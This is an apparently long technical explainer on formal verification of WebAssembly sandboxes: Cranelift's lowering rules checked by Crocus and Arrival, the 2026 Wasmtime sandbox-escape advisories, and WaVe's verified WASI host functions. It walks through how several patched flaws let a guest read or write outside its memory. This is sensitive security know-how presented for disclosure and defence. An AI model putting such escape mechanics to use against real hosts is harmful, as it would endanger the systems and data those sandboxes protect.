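VanHattum and colleagues put the exposed range at 6 to 34 GB from the sandbox, and a guest could read and write there without any error.

Once it had 13 specifications for the x86-64 terms involved, Crocus found the flaw in under a second. In its counterexample, x is 0xD0000920, the shift is two places, the constant offset is 0x30C04100 and the base is zero. The correct address is 0x70C06580, but the machine code computes 0x370C06580, which is 12 GiB too high.

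The Cranelift developers already knew about this bug and had fixed it by deleting the rule. But Crocus found a similar faulty rule that they had missed, even though they had closely reviewed the addressing rules after the first discovery. This rule lacked the widening step and would have mishandled any address held as a 32-bit value. No guest could have exploited the bug because no front end generated such addresses for 64-bit machines, though nothing in Cranelift prevented a front end from doing so. The developers patched the bug immediately.

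### What Crocus proved, and how little of the compiler that was

In their main project with Crocus, VanHattum and colleagues checked the ARM64 rules for every integer operation in Wasm 1.0. Wasm programs compute addresses with integers, so errors in these rules are the most likely to become security holes. They chose ARM64 over x86-64 because it was less well tested.

The verification took 136 specifications, totaling about 1,000 lines. The 98 rules gave 377 combinations of rule and integer width. Crocus proved 245 correct, 104 could never occur, and 28 timed out after six hours. The timeouts involved multiplication, division, remainder and counting the 1 bits in a number, which are hard for SMT solvers at large widths. When the researchers deliberately introduced a flaw into each rule that timed out, the solver found it within ten seconds. This makes an undiscovered bug in those rules less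 likely but does not rule one out.

Four of the combinations pass only under a looser condition than strict equality. Cranelift tends to rewrite $A \ge B+1$ as $A > B$, because even constants fit into an ARM64 instruction more often than odd ones. The rewrite changes both the flags and the test that the next instruction applies to them. Crocus therefore has to compare the final true or false result, since only that stays the same.

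VanHattum and colleagues also tried Crocus on two known ARM64 bugs. One was in counting how many consecutive bits after the sign bit are equal to it. For the 8-bit value 11111100, the answer is 5. Cranelift widened the value to 32 bits with zeros, counted 23 such bits, subtracted 24 for the added width and got −1. The other was a 2022 vulnerability in division by constants. They found its cause while writing the specification, before running anything. The term that loads a constant could not indicate whether to widen it as signed or unsigned, and no single choice was right for both signed and unsigned division.

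In another case, a developer had added a mid-end rule that passed code review and then broke a test. It rewrote (x AND y) OR z as x OR z, which is valid only if z is the bitwise NOT of y. The rule checked for this, but an ISLE condition counted as met whenever its Rust function returned any value, even "false", so the rule always applied. The researchers extended Crocus to mid-end rules and got a counterexample in less than two hours. When x = 01, y = 10 and z = 00, the original expression gives 00 and the replacement gives 01.

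Crocus still left most of instruction selection unverified. Cranelift used 253 different lowering rules to compile the Wasm 1.0 test suite, and Crocus had verified 50 of them (19.8%). Crocus could describe only operations that compute a value, not memory reads, memory writes or traps, which are the operations a sandbox depends on most directly.

### Chaining rules together

Crocus also needed a hand-written specification for every helper, and it did not check that those specifications were correct. Arrival eliminates most of them by replacing a helper's name with the helper's own rules.

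For example, the ARM64 rule for the bitwise AND of x and y calls a helper that several bitwise operations share. The helper has five rules. One applies when y is a value shifted left by a constant, because ARM64 can do the shift and the AND in a single instruction. Substituting this rule into the original one gives a longer rule, or chain, that leads from "x AND (z shifted left by k)" to the helper for the shifted instruction, whose rules Arrival can substitute in turn. The other four rules produce four more chains. None of the chains contains the shared helper, so nobody has to specify it.

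Chaining rules is difficult because every substitution multiplies the number of chains. Some rules can call themselves without limit. For example, one rule for combined multiplication and addition removes a minus sign from an operand and starts over, and an operand can have any number of nested minus signs. Even without such rules, unrestricted chaining of the ARM64 rules would produce over 487 million combinations.

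Most terms (94%) have four rules or fewer, and most of that growth comes from a few terms that branch heavily or are widely used. Developers therefore write specifications for those few terms. Arrival ends a chain when it reaches a specified term and starts a new set of chains from there. If each chain is correct, then by induction the whole path from CLIF to machine instructions is correct.

Verification must also account for rule priorities. To choose an operand size, Cranelift has one rule for types that fit in 32 bits and a lower-priority rule for types that fit in 64. An 8-bit type also fits in 64 bits, so the lower-priority rule is correct only because Cranelift tries the other rule first. A developer can tell Arrival to assume that the higher-priority rule did not match. A developer who forgets will get a false alarm but never a false proof, because Arrival then checks impossible cases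 as well as possible ones.

### Memory and traps in a handful of variables

McLoughlin and colleagues noticed that a single lowering typically performs at most one load or store. Verifying it therefore rarely requires modeling memory as a huge array of bytes, which makes solvers very slow. It is enough to check that the CLIF code and the machine code perform the same load or store.

Arrival describes a load with three facts: whether it happens, how many bits it reads and at which address. It keeps one set of these facts for the CLIF side, marked $C$ below, and one for the machine side, marked $M$. Every lowering must then satisfy

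$$\text{active}_C = \text{active}_M, \qquad \text{active}_C \Rightarrow \bigl(\text{size}_C = \text{size}_M \,\wedge\, \text{addr}_C = \text{addr}_M\bigr)$$

Stores work in much the same way. For traps, each side has a single true-or-false variable, and the two must be equal.

Both sides also share a variable for the value loaded from memory. Suppose CLIF requires widening a loaded byte with copies of its sign bit, but the machine instruction widens it with zeros. The addresses and sizes agree, but the solver can find a byte, such as 11111011, for which the final results differ.

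For sandboxing, the most important requirement is that the two addresses be equal. An ARM64 rule with the same fault as CVE-2023-26489 would violate it, and Arrival would report inputs for which the addresses differ.

### Taking the instructions' meaning from Arm

Crocus used hand-written descriptions of the machine instructions. Arrival derives most of its descriptions from Arm's machine-readable specification, using a modified version of ASLP, the tool that Sotoudeh and Yedidia used to prove LFI's checker sound.

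ASLP works on complete instructions, such as "add 291 to x5 and put the result in x4". A compiler rule, however, has to be correct for every constant and every register. The family of instructions that combine a register with a 12-bit constant has

$$4 \times 2 \times 32 \times 32 \times 2 \times 4096 = 67{,}108{,}864$$

members, counting the arithmetic operations, operand sizes, destination registers, source registers, positions of the constant and constants.

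McLoughlin and colleagues treated the 12 bits of the constant as unknown and used one typical register to represent the others, since nearly all ARM64 registers behave alike. That left $4 \times 2 \times 2 = 16$ templates, each yielding one short formula. In total, they described 559 templates in 39 families. About 1,900 lines of configuration produced 12,608 lines of specification.

A template with the constant in the wrong position would describe the wrong instruction. Arrival therefore generates all concrete encodings of each template and compares them with the output of Cranelift's assembler. This check caught one such mistake, and it means readers no longer have to trust much of the ARM64 assembler.

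Not all hand-written descriptions have been replaced. The researchers wrote the meaning of two families by hand, shifts by a constant and bitwise logic with a constant, because these use a very intricate part of Arm's specification. They did the same for Cranelift's internal "trap if" instruction, which has no counterpart in Arm's specification, and they copied 15 floating-point routines line by line from Arm's manual.

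### Dividing −128 by −1

A signed 8-bit integer ranges from −128 to 127. Dividing −128 by −1 should give 128, which does not fit, so CLIF requires a trap. On ARM64, Cranelift's code tests for this case before it divides.

The test adds 1 to the divisor and checks for zero, which shows whether the divisor was −1. If it was, the code subtracts 1 from the number being divided and traps if the subtraction overflows, which should happen only for the smallest possible number. This works for 32-bit integers because −2,147,483,648 minus 1 doesn't fit in 32 bits.

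But the helper that generates these instructions could choose only between 32-bit and 64-bit subtraction. For an 8-bit division, the generated code therefore computed −128 − 1 = −129 in 32 bits. This did not overflow, so the code did not trap. It divided and got 128, whose lowest eight bits represent −128, and the program continued with that wrong answer. The same happened with −32,768 in 16-bit divisions.

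Arrival chained together the 12 rules that translate the division into nine machine instructions, and the solver found a counterexample in under nine seconds. Wasm has no 8-bit or 16-bit integer types, so no Wasm guest could trigger the bug. Other compilers that use Cranelift, such as an experimental one for Rust, could.

VanHattum and colleagues had counted signed division as verified, but Crocus could not express traps and did not check the code of the helper that tests for overflow. It relied on a hand-written specification that did not include the fault, so the solver's proof was valid but rested on a false premise.

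Arrival still has premises of this kind, but fewer. Automation supplies about 60% of the 410 specifications it needs, through Arm's specification, chaining or ISLE's own type definitions. People wrote the other 160, including 60 for CLIF operations, which have no official definition, and 84 for functions written in Rust, which Arrival, like Crocus, assumes to be correct.

### Behind the figure of 10,807

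McLoughlin and colleagues ran Arrival on the ARM64 rules for Wasm 1.0's arithmetic, conversions, loads and stores. A case here is one rule chain with particular integer or floating-point types.

| Operations | Rule chains | Cases proved | Timeouts | Cases that cannot occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 5,832 | 10,368 | 0 | 0 |
| Floating point | 97 | 66 | 0 | 19 |
| Integer and other | 283 | 373 | 27 | 163 |
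| Total | 6,212 | 10,807 | 27 | 182 |

With a limit of four hours per case, only 0.2% of the cases that can occur timed out. However, loads and stores make up 96% of the proved cases, because many combinations of rules can translate them into machine code. Among integer operations, 27 of 400 possible cases, or nearly 7%, remain unproved. These cover some divisions and remainders and the counting of 1 bits, largely the same operations that Crocus could not verify. These gaps are less dangerous for security than gaps in loads and stores would be, because a wrong address may let the guest escape its sandbox, which a wrong remainder by itself does not.

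McLoughlin and colleagues also wanted a check quick enough to run routinely. With a limit of 60 seconds per case, the whole run took just over ten minutes on a 16-core desktop, and 55 cases timed out instead of 27. They summarise this as 97.8% verified within 11 minutes, which matches 10,779 proofs out of 11,016 cases. That total includes the 182 cases that can never occur, and excluding them would raise the figure to 99.5%.

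### What lies outside the proofs

These proofs start from CLIF code and end with machine instructions that still use virtual registers. If Wasmtime leaves out a bounds check when it translates a program into CLIF, correct lowering rules will still produce machine code without the check.

| Part of Wasmtime | Evidence from this work |
|---|---|
| Translation from Wasm to CLIF, including bounds checks | None |
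| Mid-end optimisations | Isolated rules |
| ARM64 lowering of Wasm 1.0 arithmetic, loads and stores | Arrival's proofs, with 27 cases open |
| ARM64 lowering of vector and atomic instructions, control flow and stack operations | None |
| Lowering for x86-64 | A few rules checked with Crocus |
| Lowering for s390x and RISC-V | None |
| Register allocation | A checker that developers use in fuzzing |
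| ARM64 assembler | Encodings compared for the instructions that Arrival models |
| Winch, Wasmtime's other compiler | None |

The restriction to ARM64 is mostly due to which specifications are available. Arm publishes a machine-readable one, while Intel had promised one but not yet released it when McLoughlin and colleagues wrote. RISC-V has a formal specification, but fewer people use Cranelift's RISC-V code. x86-64 has hardly any proofs, although most production systems have historically run Cranelift on it, according to the Bytecode Alliance. ARM64 also gets less testing. The Alliance acknowledges that nobody continuously fuzzes either Wasmtime compiler on ARM64, because the Google service it relies on has no ARM64 machines.

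Mid-end optimisations affect how much of lowering the verification covers. McLoughlin and colleagues selected rules based on which CLIF operations the translation from Wasm can produce. The mid-end may introduce other operations, which can reach lowering rules that Arrival never examined. Jang (2026) asked in *The new rule verifier* in January whether Arrival could check the mid-end's own rules, and VanHattum replied that it could, though some of the work was unfinished.

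Register allocation has a different safeguard, a checker in the *regalloc2 0.6.1* source code on docs.rs that follows symbolic values through the finished allocation. Suppose virtual register v7 holds an index. The allocator first keeps it in x3, then saves it to stack slot 2 to free x3, and later reloads it into x5. The checker records that x3, slot 2 and then x5 hold v7, so it accepts an instruction that originally read v7 and now reads x5. If the allocator had overwritten slot 2 with v12 before the reload, x5 would hold v12 and the checker would report an error.

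A successful check proves that the allocator assigned registers correctly for one program, but the allocator could still make a mistake on another. Cranelift's developers use the checker mainly to detect errors while fuzzing. In a discussion on the Bytecode Alliance's development stream, a contributor measured a drop in fuzzing speed from 26 to 10 test programs a second with the checker switched on.

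Arrival's verification of Cranelift's rules does not cover Winch, the newer of Wasmtime's two compilers. Four of the eleven flaws that the Alliance's developers found with AI tools in spring 2026 were in Winch.

Even within the covered area, the proofs apply only to the rules as they stood when the researchers ran the solver. Wasmtime's developers merged Crocus in October 2024 (Bytecode Alliance, *wasmtime / PR #9178 ISLE*, 2024), and the Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime 26.0* announcement describes it as initial support. The developers left its tests switched off in the automatic checks that run on every change, and a faulty ARM64 rule later entered Wasmtime in version 32.

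## How did a sandbox escape get past the verification of Cranelift?

The faulty ARM64 rule from version 32 stayed in Wasmtime for about a year. The project's developers found it in spring 2026 by using language models to search the code. A verifier that could detect the error already existed, but nobody had run it on the changed rule.

### Three weeks and eleven flaws

Shun Kashiwa of the University of California San Diego built the search system. Its agents searched Wasmtime's code for likely flaws, then tried to confirm each one with a program that triggered it. Kashiwa and developers from Mozilla, Akamai and F5 focused on the most security-sensitive code: the two compilers, Cranelift and Winch, and the parts of the runtime that use unsafe Rust.

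On April 9, 2026, the Bytecode Alliance published 12 security advisories, three times as many as in all of 2025. Eleven came from the search, and a user found the other during ordinary use. Two of the 11 were critical sandbox escapes, which doubled the number of critical advisories in Wasmtime's history. The search found less after its first week and no new security flaws after its second. This suggests that these models and prompts had found what they could, but not that the code was free of errors. According to its release notes, the Bytecode Alliance's *wasmtime-cli 44.0.0* also fixed many minor problems that language models had found.

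Some of the flaws involve components, Wasm programs that exchange strings and other structured values through Wasmtime. One flaw is in the pooling allocator, which reuses one guest's memory area for the next guest.

| Location | Flaws | What went wrong | Could a proof of Cranelift's lowering rules catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cranelift on ARM64 | 1 (critical) | Access to the wrong address | Yes |
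| Cranelift on x86-64 | 1 | Load of 16 bytes instead of 8 | Yes, but the proofs did not cover this rule |
| Winch | 4 (1 critical) | Access outside the sandbox, faulty table operations | No |
| Strings passed between components | 3 | Out-of-bounds reads and writes, crashes | No |
| Flags passed between components | 1 | Crash | No |
| Pooling allocator | 1 | Data left over from an earlier guest | No |

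Even a complete proof of the lowering rules would therefore have addressed only two of the 11. Methods that take less work than a proof might have caught some of the rest. Wasmtime's fuzzers tested whether components pass valid strings correctly but never tested invalid ones, and the Alliance thinks doing so could have exposed all three string flaws.

At least two of the other flaws arose because two parts of Wasmtime had become inconsistent. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34946* attributes one to a refactoring that left Winch with an outdated way of numbering tables, which let a guest crash the host. The other was in the pooling allocator, where the compiler and the runtime used different tests to decide whether the code could rely on memory permissions. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34988*, the runtime could then skip a reset that the compiled code depended on and leave one guest's data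 readable by the next.

The x86-64 flaw in Cranelift was an error in lowering f64x2.splat, which copies a 64-bit floating-point number into both halves of a 128-bit register. JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-1357* reports that on processors without the SSE3 instructions, Cranelift's code for this operation loaded 16 bytes instead of 8. In a memory of 65,536 bytes, a correct load at index 65,528 ends at the boundary, but the faulty load reads eight bytes past it. The guest could not see those bytes without a second bug, but the oversized load could crash the host in some configurations. Arrival's comparison of load sizes would reject this code, but its proofs cover neither x86-64 nor vector operations.

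### The escape through Winch

Winch's critical flaw, CVE-2026-34987, involved a 32-bit offset stored in a 64-bit register. Winch treated the upper half of the register as zero, even though it might not be. Suppose the lower half holds 16 and the lowest bit of the upper half is set. The offset should be 16, but the access lands $2^{32}+16$, or 4,294,967,312, bytes past the start of memory.

According to OSV's *CVE-2026-34987* (2026), the developers' first test program could reach up to 32 KiB before the guest's memory or about 4 GiB after its start. Neither guard regions nor explicit bounds checks prevented this, and variants might have reached any address in the process. The test program worked on ARM64. Winch makes the same assumption on x86-64, though a guest may be unable to exploit it there. The flaw had been in Winch since version 25.0.0. Wasmtime uses Cranelift by default, so only hosts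 that had chosen Winch were affected.

### One address to check, another to load

The critical flaw in Cranelift, CVE-2026-34971, resembles CVE-2023-26489. In both cases, Cranelift wrongly folded a shift of the index into a memory access.

An ARM64 load can shift its index left before adding it to the base address, but only by the amount that matches the size of the access, which is two bits for a four-byte value. Cranelift may therefore merge a separate shift into the load only if it shifts by exactly that amount.

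JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* gives the pattern that went wrong:

    load(iadd(base, ishl(index, amt)))

This is a load from the sum of a base address and an index shifted left by a constant, amt. The rule masked amt, keeping only some of its bits, before testing whether it was the right amount. Some masking is legitimate because shift amounts wrap around, so shifting a 64-bit number by 66 places means shifting it by 2. But the rule used the wrong mask, so it also accepted wrong amounts.

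A toy machine with 8-bit addresses shows the effect. The numbers here are illustrative and are not Cranelift's. Shift amounts on this machine run from 0 to 7, so a correct mask keeps three bits. Suppose the faulty rule keeps only two, and a guest shifts the index 32 left by six places to load a four-byte value. Six is 110 in binary, and its lowest two bits are 10, or two. The rule therefore matches and produces a load that shifts by two places instead of six:

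$$(32 \ll 6) \bmod 256 = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad (32 \ll 2) \bmod 256 = 128$$

If the guest has 16 bytes of memory starting at address 100, the bounds check computes offset 0 with the correct shift and allows the access. But the load uses the other shift and reads from address 228, far outside the guest's memory.

The bounds check does its job correctly, but for a different address from the one that the load uses. On a real ARM64 machine, a guest could use such a disagreement to read and write arbitrary host memory. Three conditions had to hold:

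- Cranelift was compiling for ARM64.
- The guest had a 64-bit memory. With a 32-bit memory, the code must widen the index before adding it to a 64-bit base, which changes the pattern.
- Wasmtime's mitigations against Spectre attacks were off. When they are on, Cranelift puts a conditional instruction between the address calculation and the load, so the rule does not match.

Wasmtime accepts 64-bit memories by default, but it also turns on Spectre mitigations by default. These mitigations happened to protect ARM64 hosts with default settings, although they were meant for a different kind of attack. A host could lose this protection unintentionally, because turning off signals-based traps, the mechanism that converts hardware faults into Wasm traps, also automatically turns off the Spectre mitigations.

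Fallin's proof-carrying code would not have caught this bug, because it supported only 32-bit memories.

### A model of older rules

OSV's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10 and traces it to version 32.0.0. The FreeBSD package history in FreshPorts' *libwasmtime* (2023) shows version 31.0.0 in March 2025 and a new major version about once a month, so the faulty rule was in released versions for roughly a year.

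Arrival's proofs covered ARM64 loads and stores, but not the changes in version 32. Nobody had updated the formal model to match those changes. When the developers updated it after the language-model search, the solver reported the same bug.

The solver could find the flaw even though McLoughlin and colleagues had chosen their rules to cover Wasm 1.0, which has no 64-bit memories, because Arrival checks every input that matches a rule, whether or not a guest could produce it. Fuzzing would have needed a random program with a 64-bit memory and a suitable shift, running on ARM64 with the mitigations off. The Bytecode Alliance does not know whether continuous fuzzing on ARM64 would have found either of the critical flaws.

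Arrival's quick run takes about eleven minutes, so computer time was not the obstacle. Keeping a model current also takes human work, because a developer who adds a helper function may have to describe it before the solver can check any rule that uses it. Jang ran into this in January 2026, when Arrival stopped with an error because one term had no specification.

When the researchers proposed adding Crocus to Wasmtime's repository, they warned that a separate copy could quickly become out of date (Bytecode Alliance, *git-wasmtime*, 2024). Yet Arrival remained outside the repository, and in January 2026 VanHattum told Jang that the team was working to move it into the repository that spring. Moving it earlier would not have been enough on its own, because Crocus was already in the repository when the faulty rule was added, but its tests were switched off.

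In January 2026, McLoughlin handled a simpler problem differently, by adding a check to the ISLE compiler, which turns the lowering rules into Rust. Some rules could call themselves repeatedly, so a guest could make Cranelift run out of stack space and crash. According to the Bytecode Alliance's record of the change, the ISLE compiler now rejects rules that can lead back to the same term unless a developer has explicitly marked that term. The check establishes far less than Arrival does, but it always applies to the current rules because it runs whenever they are compiled.

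### Did the proofs fail, or did nobody run them?

One could read the escape as a failure of verification. The bug was in an ARM64 memory access, the area where Arrival had proved the most cases, and a host that relied on Cranelift's verification would have had no protection from the bug.

The other reading is that the verification worked but nobody ran it on the new code. Changing the rule did not make the old proofs false, and the same method exposed the error once the developers applied it to the new rule. This is the better account of the method, but the developers updated the model after they knew about the bug. Arrival relies on hand-written descriptions of what Rust functions do, and a hand-written description had already caused Crocus to miss an error in signed division. Someone updating the model in 2025 might have described what the masking was supposed to do, not what it did, and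 the faulty rule could then have passed verification.

The two readings have the same consequence for users, though, because a proof about a rule in version 31 does not protect anyone running version 32 if that rule has changed. Anyone who claims that Cranelift "has been formally verified" should specify which rules and which version. Cranelift's developers are more careful on their website, where they say that they work with academic groups to verify "parts of the compiler".

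### The 2021 bug at Fastly

An up-to-date proof of the lowering rules would probably have missed the 2021 bug at Fastly, because the bug depended on how two compiler stages interacted.

Cranelift left out the step of widening a 32-bit index because 32-bit instructions on x86-64 clear the upper half of a register. That is correct as long as the index stays in its register. But if too many values were in use, the register allocator saved the index to the stack and guaranteed to preserve only its 32 bits. When it reloaded the index, it filled the upper half with copies of the sign bit. An index of 4,294,963,200 became −4,096, and the access landed 4,096 bytes before the start of the guest's memory.

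A solver that checks only the lowering would not report an error, because the upper half of the register is zero at that stage. The 2023 bug and the Winch escape also involved unwanted bits in the upper half of a register. The three errors arose in register allocation, in instruction selection and in a different compiler, so proving one of these correct would not rule out errors in the others.

Fastly noticed the problem in its logs, according to *Prevent Wasm Compiler Bugs Early* by iximeow and Fallin. A server process had crashed several times after a guest accessed addresses that no guest should have been able to reach. The guest belonged to Javier Cabrera Arteaga, a security researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology who was running experiments on the service by agreement with Fastly. He gave the engineers his source code, and they reproduced the crash and patched Cranelift.

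They also built a working exploit to find out how serious the bug was. A guest could reach at most 2 GiB backwards, and Fastly placed the guests' memories more than 4 GiB apart, so no guest could reach another's linear memory. But a guest could still reach data the runtime depended on and the previous guest's stack and globals.

An unrelated mistake limited the danger. A configuration parser read "4GB" as 4,000,000,000 bytes instead of 4,294,967,296, so the compiled code still checked indices against the lower limit. That check stopped any index that would have turned into a small negative number. An attack therefore needed a load or store with a very large constant offset, which is easy to search for. Fastly scanned every guest program that customers uploaded while the bug was present and found no such instruction.

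### What changed after April

In the April disclosure, the Bytecode Alliance promised to bring formal verification into Wasmtime's repository faster, so that automatic checks would verify every change to the lowering rules. It also said it would look for ways to fuzz both compilers continuously on ARM64 and to test that invalid programs trap. To receive Wasmtime's highest level of support, any new feature will have to go through a search by language models.

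Wasmtime's repository now contains specification files for the verifier. Its *isle.rs*, which lists the inputs to the ISLE compiler, includes shared specifications for the mid-end and all four processor families. Only ARM64 also has its own directory. Ordinary builds leave out all these files, and developers have to turn on an option called "spec" to run the verifier.

The specifications are in place, but there is no public confirmation that the verifier runs on every change, so a change like the one in version 32 might still not trigger a proof. Wasmtime's *Continuous Integration (CI)* lists formatting, documentation tests, the main test suites and short fuzzing runs, but not rule verification. That list is older than the April promises and is marked as possibly incomplete. The release notes for version 45 in the Bytecode Alliance's *wasmtime-cli 45.0.1* (2026), from May and June, do not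 mention such a check either, though Wasmtime had reached version 51.0.0 by November 21, 2026.

Proofs of lowering rules would not have helped prevent the bugs described in the next two sets of release notes. The Bytecode Alliance's *wasmtime-cli 44.0.1* (2026) reports a crash when a program allocates an oversized table, and the notes for 45.0.0 report a file-permission flaw in WASI.

An older release series received one more code-generation fix on April 30, again for x86-64. The operation f64.copysign gives one number the sign of another. When Cranelift combined it with a load, the resulting code could read 16 bytes instead of 8, according to the Bytecode Alliance's *wasmtime-cli 24.0.9* (2026). f64x2.splat had the same error. The developers had fixed copysign in newer series in January, before the language-model search, according to NixOS's *Wasmtime segfault or unused out-of-sandbox load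 with f64.copysign operator on x86-64*. The error in splat remained until April, much as a second faulty addressing rule had remained after the fix of 2023. A verifier that compared the size of every x86-64 load with the size CLIF requires could have reported both oversized loads in January, but it would need specifications for the x86-64 instructions involved.

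## What protects the functions that the host offers to the sandbox?

Even a perfect compiler cannot prevent a guest from escaping through a host function. Core Wasm covers only computation, as *Stop Hiding The Sharp Knives* (2023) explains, so a guest needs host functions to open a file or a network connection. If one of those functions deletes the wrong directory, the guest has escaped the sandbox even though all its loads and stores were in bounds.

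Many engines outside the browser offer the functions of WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface. WASI uses capabilities, which are tokens that each give access to one resource. For files, the token is a descriptor, a number that stands for a file or directory the host has opened. Before the guest starts, the host opens the directories it will share, known in Wasmtime as preopens. The guest can name a file only by giving a directory descriptor it already holds and a path relative to that directory. An ordinary program, by contrast, can name any file on the machine, and the operating system decides whether the user who started the program may open it.

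### Opening one file

Suppose the host has opened /srv/app for the guest as descriptor 3, and the guest wants to read data/list.txt in that directory. It writes the 13 characters of the path into its linear memory at index 2,000. Then it calls WASI's path_open function with the descriptor, the index, the length and some flags. The host has to do the following, and can make a mistake at every step:

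1. Check that bytes 2,000 to 2,012 lie in linear memory. The sum of index and length can overflow, as in faulty bounds checks for 64-bit memories.
2. Copy the path into the host's memory. If the host checks the path where it lies and reads it again later, another guest thread can change it in between.
3. Find the host's directory for descriptor 3. A mix-up here gives the guest another guest's files.
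4. Work out where the path leads. It may contain "..", which moves up one directory, or a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another path, possibly outside /srv/app.
5. Compare the request with the guest's permissions, such as read-only access.
6. Call the operating system with the path from step 4 and the right flags.
7. Store the new file's descriptor at an index the guest chose, which needs its own bounds check.

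Wasmer, another Wasm runtime, got step 6 wrong in its function for removing a directory. The code checked the guest's path and translated it into a safe host path, but then passed the original path to the operating system, so a guest could delete directories outside its own. Eight other Wasmer functions correctly used the translated path.

*WaVe* (Johnson, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) describes this bug and reports integer overflows, the error in step 1, in both Wasmer and the WAMR runtime. Writing the host in a memory-safe language such as Rust gives only partial protection, because a system call reads or writes whatever address it receives, and the operating system does not track which part of the process belongs to which guest.

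### WaVe's three properties

WaVe is a Wasm runtime written in Rust, and an automatic verifier checks its host functions before they ever run. WaVe's proof covers the host's side of the sandbox, which VeriWasm's proof left out, and establishes three properties:

| Property | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Memory isolation | Every memory access made for the guest lies in the guest's linear memory |
| File-system isolation | Every file the guest accesses lies in its assigned root directory |
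| Network isolation | The guest creates only TCP and UDP sockets over IPv4, and connects only to addresses on a list it cannot change |

For a buffer of $n$ bytes at address $p$, and a linear memory of $m$ bytes starting at $b$, the solver has to prove four inequalities:

$$p \ge b, \qquad p + n < b + m, \qquad b \le b + m, \qquad p \le p + n$$

The last two fail when an addition overflows, so they rule out the error in step 1. The second is slightly stricter than necessary, because it also rejects a buffer that ends exactly at the end of memory. The guest loses one byte as a result, which does no harm.

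Some calls involve many buffers. For example, readv fills a list of buffers from one file, and the guest supplies the address and length of each. WaVe must prove the four inequalities for every buffer in the list.

### How a solver checks the contracts

A function's contract consists of preconditions, which must hold when the function is called, and postconditions, which must hold when it returns. WaVe's developers write these conditions in Rust next to the function. The tool Prusti turns the code and its contracts into logical formulas, and an SMT solver looks for any input that violates a contract.

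In simplified form, WaVe's function for removing a directory ends like this:

    let host_path = translate_path(guest_path)?;
    // promised: host_path is inside the root directory
    unlinkat(root, host_path, AT_REMOVEDIR)
    // required: the path is inside the root directory

Prusti separately checks that translate_path meets its specification, which implies the requirement on unlinkat, the system call that removes the directory. If a developer made Wasmer's mistake and passed guest_path instead, the solver could not prove the requirement, and WaVe would not compile.

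Johnson and colleagues put that requirement in one place, so developers do not have to remember to write it at each system call. They use a trace, which lists every potentially dangerous action, or effect, that a host function performs. The trace exists only during verification, so it takes no time when the program runs. The seven kinds of effect include a write to memory, an access to a path and a connection to a network address. A separate file describes which effects each system call adds to the trace, and a 43-line policy defines which effects are safe.

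For any trace $t$, any host function $h$ and any arguments $a$ that a guest might choose, the solver must prove

$$\text{Safe}(t) \Rightarrow \text{Safe}\bigl(t + \text{effects}(h, a)\bigr)$$

The trace is empty when the guest starts, and an empty trace is safe. By induction, it stays safe no matter how many calls the guest makes or in what order.

This form of proof can only express conditions that hold after every call. It cannot express that the runtime eventually closes every file it opens, because files still in use remain open between calls. When the researchers later tested WaVe's trusted code, they found one bug, and it was of this kind. The code that shuts down a sandbox left a directory open, so a host that started and stopped many guests could run out of descriptors.

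### Following links without leaving the directory

File paths required the most care in WaVe. Whether the operating system follows a symbolic link depends on the system call, its flags, the link's position in the path, and how many links came before it. WaVe therefore resolves all symbolic links itself before it checks where a path leads.

The algorithm that resolves links in a path is recursive and easy to get wrong. The researchers proved only that the path it produces contains no links, except at the very end if the system call does not follow a link there. They did not have to prove that it finds the right file, so a bug could make a guest open the wrong file in its own directory, but not one outside it.

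Three further conditions keep the resulting path in the root directory. The path must be relative, it must start from the root directory's descriptor, and no part of it may climb above that directory. WaVe checks the last condition by counting levels and requires a depth of at least zero at every step. The path ./foo/bar ends at depth 2, while ./foo/../.. ends at −1, so WaVe rejects the second. Checking only the final depth would miss ../foo, which ends at depth 0 but passes through −1 and names a sibling of the root directory.

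### What the proof covers and what it assumes

The proof covers all 45 functions in the version of WASI that WaVe implements, as well as functions from a proposal for network sockets. It also covers the creation of linear memory. WaVe must reserve 8 GB, make the second half inaccessible as a guard region, and release the whole reservation at the end. No host function may move the memory's starting address, change its size, or alter the list of permitted network addresses.

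WaVe has 7,264 lines of code, of which readers must trust 1,357. The trusted code includes the 43-line policy, 567 lines describing Linux and macOS, and 548 lines that extend Prusti, which did not yet support operations on individual bits. The description of the operating systems is short because it omits almost all of their behavior. For the system call that reads a file, it states that the kernel may write a given number of bytes at a given address, but it doesn't cover disks or caches.

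An error in that description would undermine the proof, much as an error in an ISA model would undermine a proof about machine code. To test the description, the researchers made nearly all of a process's memory inaccessible, except the buffer that a call should write to, and ran the call with random arguments. If the kernel touched anything else, the call would return an error. They ran each test program for 24 hours and found no mistakes, though such tests can miss rare cases.

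Several other assumptions concern the host's surroundings:

- The root directory holds no files with special powers, such as Linux's /proc/self/mem, through which a process can rewrite its own memory.
- Each guest runs on a single thread, so nothing changes its memory during a host function.
- No other process alters the directory while WaVe is using it. Otherwise a helper outside the sandbox could swap a folder for a link just after WaVe had checked the path.
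- The compiler and the operating system's program loader work correctly.

The last of these means the paper's abstract overstates the result when it describes the runtime as completely removed from the trusted computing base. The conclusion more accurately calls the guarantee "almost complete", even when the runtime is paired with a verified compiler or a checker such as VeriWasm.

### Four runtimes, one informal standard

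Like vWasm's theorem, WaVe's three properties guarantee isolation but not correct results. Johnson and colleagues tested WaVe's correctness separately by running random sequences of calls on WaVe, Wasmtime, Wasmer and WAMR and comparing the results.

Whenever the runtimes disagreed, WaVe behaved like the majority. One disagreement concerned a function that should lengthen a file if it is too short to hold a given range of bytes, and otherwise leave it unchanged. When a guest asked for zero bytes at position zero, Wasmer emptied the file, as did Wasmtime on macOS. Wasmer also let guests write to files they had opened only for reading. If a guest opened a file twice and closed one descriptor, Wasmer made the other unusable too.

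WASI took much of its design from POSIX, the common standard for Unix systems, and both describe their functions in ordinary English. When the wording leaves a case open, two runtimes can behave differently and both be correct. This is another reason to prove only isolation, which does not require deciding what every function should return.

### Speed and upkeep

WaVe's host functions are about as fast as Wasmtime's. In a test of five common functions, calls through WaVe took 1.1 to 4.07 times as long as the same system calls made directly, and 2.16 times as long on average. Wasmtime's average was 2.43. WaVe was slower than Wasmtime on the two functions that resolve a path, because its method for following links is simpler and less optimised.

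Programs read and write files far more often than they open them, so this hardly matters in practice. The database SQLite made 811,000 calls in its speed tests, about 800,000 of them reads or writes. With WaVe, its total time in host functions was 1.11 times the operating system's own time, compared with 1.59 times with Wasmtime.

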